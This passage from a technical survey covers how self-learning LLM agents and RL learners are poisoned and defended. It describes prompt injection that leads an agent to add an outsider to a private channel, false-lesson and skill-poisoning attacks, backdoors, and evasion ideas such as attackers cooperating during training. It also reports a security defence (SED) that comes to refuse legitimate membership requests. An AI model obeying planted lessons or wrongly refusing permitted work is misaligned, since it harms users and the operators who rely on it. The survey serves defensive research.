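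### Lessons that are correct but don't transfer

The rule that BadEvolve plants is harmful in itself, so a careful reader of the skill might notice it. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the agent only correct examples. The attacker, again an ordinary user, describes an unusual problem and a method that solves it but fails on most other problems. The attacker then adds a plausible warning that something terrible would happen if the agent didn't use this method. When the agent later reviews its experience, it may store a general rule to always use the method for problems of that kind.

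The warning accounts for most of the attack's success. On maths problems, the full attack succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 15% when the attacker gave only the problem and its solution. The table shows accuracy on ordinary tasks for a simple agent using GPT-4o and for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.4.

| Agent | Tasks | Learning normally | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | Maths | 91% | 40% |
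| Simple agent | Medical questions | 87% | 43% |
| Simple agent | Using tools | 98% | 87% |
| OpenClaw | Maths | 99% | 29% |
| OpenClaw | Medical questions | 93% | 69% |
| OpenClaw | Using tools | 100% | 96% |

In the tool tasks, the attacker wanted to waste money rather than cause wrong answers. The attack raised the simple agent's steps per task from 1.2 to 2.9 and OpenClaw's from 1.3 to 3.1.

Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they reflect more thoroughly and give more weight to warnings. GPT-4o was indeed easier to attack than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The OpenClaw results are weaker evidence because both the agent and the model changed, and because OpenClaw lost less accuracy than the simple agent on medical questions.

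The false lesson persisted through 50 further harmless queries, after which the attack still succeeded 72% of the time on the tool tasks. A language model that checked inputs and memories for false or harmful content reduced the attack's success rate on maths from 59% to 40%, but reduced the rates of four older attacks to below 15%. The checker had little to detect in this attack because every example was correct.

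The attack had little effect, though, when the attacker's examples were only a small part of the batch the agent reviewed. An agent that reviews many users' cases together might therefore be harder to mislead than one that reviews a single conversation.

*SkillPoison* (2026) exploits a similar weakness in agents that learn skills. It supplies successful experiences that have passed a check, but encourages the agent to reuse the behaviour where it is no longer valid. As with a gap in a log's coverage, the agent has no record of failures that would contradict the general rule.

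### A defence that learns to block legitimate work

Some agents have a separate defence that learns from attacks. Noor and Jiang (2026) study one called SED (Self-Evolving Defense) in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*. When SED classifies an agent's action as harmful, it writes a security policy to prevent a repeat and applies it to later tasks.

The attacker hides an instruction in content the agent reads, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel on a simulated workplace messaging service. If the agent obeys, SED correctly recognises the harm. But the policy SED writes may treat adding people to channels as dangerous in general, when the problem was that the request came from untrusted content.

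With a clean defence, an agent using Nvidia's Nemotron completed all 50 legitimate membership and invitation requests over ten runs. After one such episode, it completed 18 (36%), and every run included at least one refusal. The agent still completed all the unrelated tasks, and SED still blocked the original kind of attack in all 60 attempts, so a security test would show a working defence. In a second set of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

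The policy stayed in memory during later normal use, and the success rate on legitimate requests recovered only to about 60–65%. One reason may be that SED learns from harmful behaviour, and a wrongly refused request produces none. Balloch's lava-avoiding agents had a similar problem. The explanation for SED is an inference that Noor and Jiang didn't test.

The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never obeyed it in 16 attempts each, so SED had nothing to learn from. Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly, using five methods that included forging evidence of harm and flooding its memory, but all of them failed.

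SED can make the same mistake without an attacker. It sometimes judged legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, to be harmful, and could then write a policy against them. Showing SED a similar legitimate request alongside the harmful one raised Nemotron's success rate from 52% to 82%. Automatically testing each new policy on legitimate requests raised it to 88%. With gpt-oss-120b, showing a similar request worked better than testing the policy. Neither method restored normal performance on either model.

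### Memory and skills shared by several agents

All these attacks can affect more agents if agents share what they learn. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system that collects records from many users' agents, uses them to update a central library of skills, and sends the updated skills back to every agent. The users never interact, and the agents don't have to coordinate. The system is meant to spread improvements, but it would also spread any harmful skill that entered the library.

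Few studies test this directly. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent's memory carries over to other sessions, but they don't measure harm to a second user. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that poison spreads more readily among agents that share a memory than among agents with separate ones. It also describes research in which biased evaluations in stored records affected later agents that used the same memory. That research found no safe level of contamination, even with an ideal process for condensing the records.

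Agents can pass on harmful content without a shared memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of up to one million agents in which a harmful input spread through randomly paired conversations. It also describes a study in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and then turned off their memory. Some agents passed the goals to later agents through shared files.

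Sharing also makes the damage harder to undo. In *EVOMAL* (2026), the attacker plants skills in a coding agent's library. When the agent retrieves one of them and writes a new skill, it can copy the harmful part, and it may copy that part again in later tasks. Suppose agents retrieve a planted skill in 50 tasks and copy its harmful part into a new skill in a tenth of them. An operator who then deletes only the original leaves at least five infected skills in place.

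*Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites a finding that shared memory can also leak one user's information to another through harmless interactions alone. Giving each user a separate memory would limit leaks and poisoning, but the agents would no longer learn from one another's experience.

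## Defences for fixed data and for live feedback

A fixed log gives both the attacker and the defender time to plan. Before training, operators can inspect the records, filter out suspicious ones and trace the rest to their sources. If they discover an attack later, they can delete the false records and train again. A live learner has to act on rewards soon after they arrive, and retraining can't undo the actions it has already taken. But it can check a surprising reward by trying the action again.

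### Checking and repairing a log

Inspecting the data catches crude attacks. A range check on rewards, for example, would expose some of the changes made by the attack that hides until fine-tuning. The backdoor in the racing game would be harder to spot because every recorded action was correct.

Filtering has to suit the attack. Suppose the players of the example game compare median rewards instead of averages, and genuine rewards for a joint action never vary. The log again has 2,500 records of each joint action, and the attacker wants player 2 to prefer action 2. An attacker who expects the players to compare averages needs to change the rewards by a total of about 2,167, and could do this by falsifying 1,083 rewards by a full point for each of two joint actions. Only 43% of the records for each of those joint actions would be false, so the medians would stay correct and the attack would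 fail.

An attacker who expects medians would instead change 1,251 rewards in each of the two joint actions by 0.43. The total change is then about 1,084, half of what the averages required. A median protects the learner from a few extreme values, but it makes the attack cheaper for someone who can alter just over half of the relevant records. (This calculation, like the later ones with invented numbers, is an illustration and does not appear in any of the papers.)

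If operators know who supplied each record, they can remove everything from a malicious supplier, including records that look normal. Knowing the supplier is less useful against a participant who behaved oddly during the original play, because an honest supplier may have recorded that behaviour accurately.

Retraining from a clean starting point after deleting the false records removes their influence, but it requires another full training run. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data takes less computation but is less reliable, since some backdoors survive it.

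### Learning from a log that is partly false

If operators can't tell which records are false, they can use a learning method that limits the damage. Nika and colleagues developed such methods for two-player zero-sum games in which an adversary reads the whole log and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of the records. The games' rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ features. In a game small enough to write out as a table, each combination of state and joint action has its own feature.

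One defence for fixed data replaces the ordinary regression in Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm with a robust estimator, which limits the influence of false records. Where coverage is incomplete, it also widens the gap between the algorithm's low and high estimates to allow for corruption.

No method can remove the error entirely. Here the error is the total that the two players could gain by deviating from the learned policies. For any algorithm, there is a game and a corrupted log for which, with probability at least 1/4, the error is at least proportional to

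$$H d\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $H$ is the horizon. The dimension matters because the adversary can concentrate its changes. Suppose a log has 10,000 records spread evenly over four joint actions, and the adversary falsifies 1% of them. If it puts all 100 false records into one joint action, they make up 4% of that action's 2,500 records and can shift its average by 0.04, which is $d\varepsilon$. In a longer game, false records can also distort estimates of future reward, which can be as large as $H$. A larger log doesn't help if the false share stays the same.

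The methods' upper bounds depend on what the log covers. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the error from limited data, which does shrink as the log grows. Uniform coverage means the data cover every direction in the feature space. The other rows require only a feature-based version of unilateral coverage.

| Coverage | What the adversary can change | Error from corruption |
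|---|---|---|
| Uniform, in the corrupted log | Anything in a record | $H^2 d\,\varepsilon$ |
| Unilateral, in the corrupted log | Only rewards and next states | $H^2 d\,\varepsilon$ |
| Unilateral, in the original log only | Anything in a record | $H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |
| Same, if no feature vector is close to zero | Anything in a record | $H^2 d^3\,\varepsilon$ |

The bounds in the top two rows exceed the unavoidable error by only a factor of $H$. The third row is more realistic, because an adversary who knows the method would target the records that provide the coverage. Its guarantee is much weaker, since $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 10% when 1% of the log is false. The last bound is better than the third only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/d^3$, which is 0.1% for ten features.

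Without uniform coverage, the learner also has to know how much of the log might be false. Suppose a single learner has 9,900 records of action 1 with an average reward of 0.5, and 100 records of action 2 with an average reward of 1. If the log is clean, action 2 is better. But an adversary who can replace 1% of the records might have falsified all 100, and the true average reward of action 2 might be 0. The learner sees the same log in both cases, so whichever action it chooses, it gets 0.5 less than the better action would give in one of them. Collecting a larger log with the same proportions wouldn't help.

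A learner that knows the limit on corruption can at least judge whether to trust the 100 records. With 5,000 records of each action, it wouldn't need to know the limit, because 100 false records could shift an average by at most 0.02. Nika and colleagues extend an existing proof for one learner to games by giving the second player only one action. But their paper is inconsistent about whether the estimator they use under uniform coverage requires the value of $\varepsilon$.

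*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to any number of agents and to logs of preferences, which record which episode in each pair each agent prefers. The method estimates the agents' rewards with a robust procedure, then looks for the joint policy from which the agents could gain least by deviating. Its error grows almost linearly with $\varepsilon$ under uniform coverage and with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ under unilateral coverage. In both cases, it grows with the number of agents.

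The guarantee for uniform coverage is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the full theorem contains a factor of at least $e^H$, which is nearly 500 million for a game with 20 steps. Both methods also have to evaluate every joint policy, which is impractical. Aiming for a coarse correlated equilibrium under unilateral coverage makes the computation much faster and keeps the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ dependence.

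All these guarantees hold even if the adversary knows the defence, but only while the share of false records stays within the assumed limit. Operators who set a higher limit as a precaution have to distrust more records that are genuine but rare.

### Live learners that tolerate some false feedback

A single live learner can adapt to an unknown amount of corruption, which an offline learner with incomplete coverage can't do. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) combine optimism with action elimination, in which a learner stops considering actions that the evidence shows to be worse. Their method allows for false rewards and altered transitions. Its regret is close to the best possible when nobody interferes, and rises gradually with the total corruption.

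According to *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the earlier method's worst-case regret grows as $C\sqrt{T} + C^2$, where $C$ is the number of corrupted episodes and $T$ is the total number. If 1,000 of a million episodes are corrupted, each term equals a million. A learner that can lose at most 1 per episode could never lose more than that, so the bound gives it no protection. This much corruption is realistic, because attacks that penalise only departures from a target need a number of interventions that grows with $\sqrt{T}$. The 2021 paper removes the product $C\sqrt{T}$, so corruption adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. It also considers only one learner.

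Better exploration isn't enough if an attacker can change the rewards without limit. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) therefore lets a single learner in a one-step problem check the true reward for its chosen action. Checking every reward would make the attack harmless but would take too many resources, so the paper studies how few checks are enough.

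The number of checked rewards needed depends on how close the actions' average rewards are. In the example game, player 2's actions differ by 1/3 in average reward when player 1 always chooses action 1. If the rewards are noisy but stay between 0 and 1, then by a standard bound, 79 checked rewards per action are enough to identify the better action with at least 95% confidence. For a difference of 0.01, the same bound gives about 88,000 per action.

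A learner should look for attacks by checking the rewards for actions it rarely takes. In the example game, the live attack that requires the least falsification makes every reward that player 2 receives for action 1 false, so a single check would reveal it. An attacker who knows about the checks could falsify only some of these rewards, but if 20% were false, ten random checks would still detect the attack 89% of the time.

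Checking rewards also works only if the attacker can't alter the rewards being checked. Even then, it doesn't stop an attacker who replaces actions, because the environment returns the true reward for the replacement action. It doesn't help against a hostile participant either, since every reward is genuine.

### Choosing a policy that allows for the attacker

A defender who knows how an attack works can try to reverse it. In *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023) study a single learner that faces a new poisoned reward function in every round. Each round is therefore an offline problem, but the defender learns from one round to the next.

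The attacker alters the reward function so that a target policy looks best by some margin. The defender guesses this margin and works out which true reward functions the attacker could have started from. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those functions. Guessing too high or too low can lead to a worse policy. After each round, the defender learns how well its policy actually did and adjusts its guesses with the no-regret algorithm Exp3.

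Learning the margin is easier than learning a policy from past results alone. One test environment has nine states with two actions in each, so it has 512 policies, but the defender considers only 20 margins. With $D$ options and $T$ rounds, the regret bound grows as $\sqrt{T D \ln D}$. Leaving out constants, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 775 for 20 options and about 5,650 for 512. In the experiment, the defender that learned the margin settled much sooner than one that learned the policy directly. Ignoring the attack, or always guessing a margin of 0.5, made regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

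After each round, the attacker in this study sees the defender's policy and how the defender chooses its guesses. But the defender has to know the form of the attack. If the attacker switches between forms and the defender can't tell which one is in use, the defender's regret relative to a defence that does know can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

A defender can instead prepare for the worst possible attack. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) models this as a game in which the victim commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses its best response. The attacker may be able to change the state or the victim's observations, actions or rewards. Against a fixed policy, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which standard methods solve efficiently.

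Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can change observations. If it can't, and the victim sees the full state, the victim can plan efficiently by working backwards from the last step and allowing for the attacker's best response at each step.

McMahan and colleagues illustrate a defence in a 10-by-10 grid with patches of lava, where the attacker can interfere only in two areas near the edges. The best ordinary policy earned a reward of 3. Changing the victim's observations reduced this to −100, and changing its actions reduced it to −160. The defensive policy went between the two areas and still earned 3. This worked because a safe route existed and the victim knew where attacks were possible.

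The victim's policy in this model doesn't learn during use, so the defence protects it from interference but not from poisoned training. The method can treat several victims as one agent that chooses joint actions, but this again becomes impractical for large teams.

### Training a learner against attackers

Another defence is to train a learner against attacks before use. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) does this with a transformer whose weights stay fixed after training. In use, the transformer learns from its context, a record of its recent actions and rewards. An attacker can poison this learning by falsifying the rewards.

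During training, the learner faces many tasks, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to reduce the learner's true reward, while the learner trains to predict the best action from the falsified record. A fixed attacker changes the reward for each action by a set amount. An adaptive attacker is another transformer, which chooses its changes based on the earlier interactions.

In the main test, a learner chooses among five actions 500 times, and attackers can falsify 40% of the rewards. The table shows total regret, which would be about 167 for a learner choosing at random. The attackers had trained against the attack-trained learners, and the other two learners faced the same attackers.

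| Learner | Adaptive attack | Fixed attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against adaptive attackers | 37.1 | 38.0 | 21.3 |
| Trained against fixed attackers | 88.1 | 22.8 | 13.8 |
| Same transformer, no attack training | 97.9 | 61.6 | 12.1 |
| crUCB, a corruption-robust algorithm | 85.1 | 88.4 | 15.8 |

Training against fixed attackers gave almost no protection from adaptive ones. Training against adaptive attackers more than halved the regret under adaptive attack, but gave higher regret under fixed attack and probably also without an attack. The learner trained against adaptive attackers also did worse than crUCB when the false rewards were random, with a regret of 41.4 compared with 32.0.

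Sasnauskas and colleagues tested each learner against an attacker that had trained on a different copy of the learner, so that no learner faced an attack it had already seen. An attacker that could train on the exact learner it would attack might do more damage. The method also needs someone to supply the best action during training. When 30% of the supplied actions were second-best, the regret of a learner trained and tested against fixed attackers rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

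All these tests used one learner. Keeping the weights fixed should let operators remove the effect of false rewards by clearing the context, although the learner then also loses what it has correctly learned about the task.

### When a teammate may be compromised

Live experience may never reveal what a compromised teammate could do. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies a team that plans a joint action at each step. Compromised members see the plan and can then replace their own actions. The learner sees the plan, the rewards and the states, but not who is compromised or what those members actually do. It has to find a policy that works well even if they take the most damaging actions available to them.

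Suppose agent 1 has two actions and agent 2 is compromised. The reward is 1 in every round as long as agent 2 cooperates. In one version of the game, agent 2 could cut the reward to 0 whenever agent 1 chooses action 1. In the other, it could do so only when agent 1 chooses action 2. If agent 2 cooperates throughout training, both versions produce the same data, so any learner will choose the unsafe action in at least half of the rounds on average in at least one version. Sun and Wang prove that such a pair of games exists, and that this holds even if the learner knows which agent is compromised.

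They also give an algorithm whose total shortfall from the best worst-case result is at most

$$\text{a term that grows with } H^2 S\sqrt{AK} \;+\; D_K ,$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of joint actions and $K$ the number of episodes. $D_K$ is the difference between what the team actually earned and what it would have earned if the attacker had done its worst against the same policies. If the attacker does its worst from the start, $D_K$ is zero and the team learns to defend itself. An attacker who knows this can cooperate during training and strike later.

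This is one of the few guarantees for live learning by a team. But $\sqrt{A}$ is very large for a large team, and Sun and Wang don't show that the algorithm's optimisation step is efficient. The algorithm also controls the whole team centrally, so the guarantee doesn't cover agents that learn separately.

### Detecting backdoors during use

BehaviorGuard, the detector that Yu and colleagues developed, looks for unusual behaviour without knowing the trigger. It rests on their finding that a backdoor subtly changes a policy's action probabilities even when the trigger is absent. For a single agent, it measures the drift at each step as

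$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2 ,$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its average and standard deviation in clean runs. Suppose each of two actions normally has a probability of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the probabilities move to 0.8 and 0.2, the drift is 9, compared with 1 for a move to 0.6 and 0.4.

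If the drift stays high for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts to intervene. At each step, it has a 50% chance of replacing the agent's action with the most common action at that point in clean runs. It has separate versions for competing and cooperating agents to account for how agents affect each other's behaviour.

On four Atari games, the detection score was higher for a backdoored run than for a clean one more than 90% of the time. The alarm threshold is set so that about 5% of the clean baseline runs exceed it. The table shows average win rates in the multi-agent tests.

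| Task | Original agent, no attack | Backdoor active | Backdoor active, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, QMIX algorithm | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| Cooperative, COMA algorithm | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% |
| Competitive, blocking an opponent | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Competitive, sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Competitive, race to a goal | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |

BehaviorGuard also recovered about 95% of the lost performance in cooperative tasks where a sequence of agents' actions triggered the attack, as in the StarCraft attack on one team member. On single-agent tasks, it took 19 minutes to prepare and 16 minutes to run 1,000 episodes, which took 14 minutes without a defence. Three rival methods took between 1.3 and 6.75 hours in total.

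The method needs trustworthy records of clean behaviour, which someone who buys a policy from an unknown supplier may not have. It also suits a finished policy better than one that keeps learning, because ordinary learning changes action probabilities too. Yu and colleagues say that new opponents or updated policies may require recalibration. They haven't tested an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the backdoor to keep drift low.

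### Delays, limits and rollback

Operators can also limit the damage without changing the learning algorithm.

| Control | What it can stop | Cost | How an informed attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay updates | False feedback that operators find in time | Slower learning from honest feedback | Use a fixed attack that needs no response from the learner |
| Cap each source's influence | A large attack from one source | Loss of useful data from large honest sources | Use several accounts |
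| Keep checkpoints for rollback | Lasting damage to weights, memories or skills | Storage, and loss of later learning | Stay hidden until operators delete the clean versions |
| Test on trusted data before release | Visible loss of performance | Time, and a test set that attackers can't influence | Use a trigger that the tests don't contain |
| Test again after a short trial of adaptation | Damage that appears only during further training | Extra training | Delay the effect until after the trial |

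Noor and Jiang measured one of these controls directly. They found that testing new security policies on legitimate requests made wrongful refusals less common but didn't eliminate them. The figures below come from experiments on attacks, so they show what a control would have to catch, not how often it would succeed.

Caps could work well where an attack needs a minimum amount of poison, but their strength depends on the checks on who can open an account. The customer-service backdoor needed about 100 directly poisoned traces, so a limit of 40 per source would stop an attacker with one account, but probably not one with three. The attack on financial news worked with 100 malicious votes, so a limit of ten votes per user would force the attacker to open ten accounts.

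How far operators have to roll back a model depends on how soon they discover the attack. If the model updates every five hours and discovery takes 30 days, they have to go back 144 versions and lose a month of learning. They also have to remove the false records from storage.

Tests on trusted data can miss a backdoor such as BadEvolve's, which barely affects ordinary tasks. A trial run of adaptation can reveal attacks that appear during later training, but only if it is long enough. The language model that learned to consult an attacker's server showed no sign of this on its training questions for the first 144 steps.

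A trial also has to resemble the real training. If operators block outside connections during the trial, the model can't learn to rely on the attacker's server, and it may start doing so only after they restore access. If they allow connections, the attacker can keep the server offline until the trial ends.
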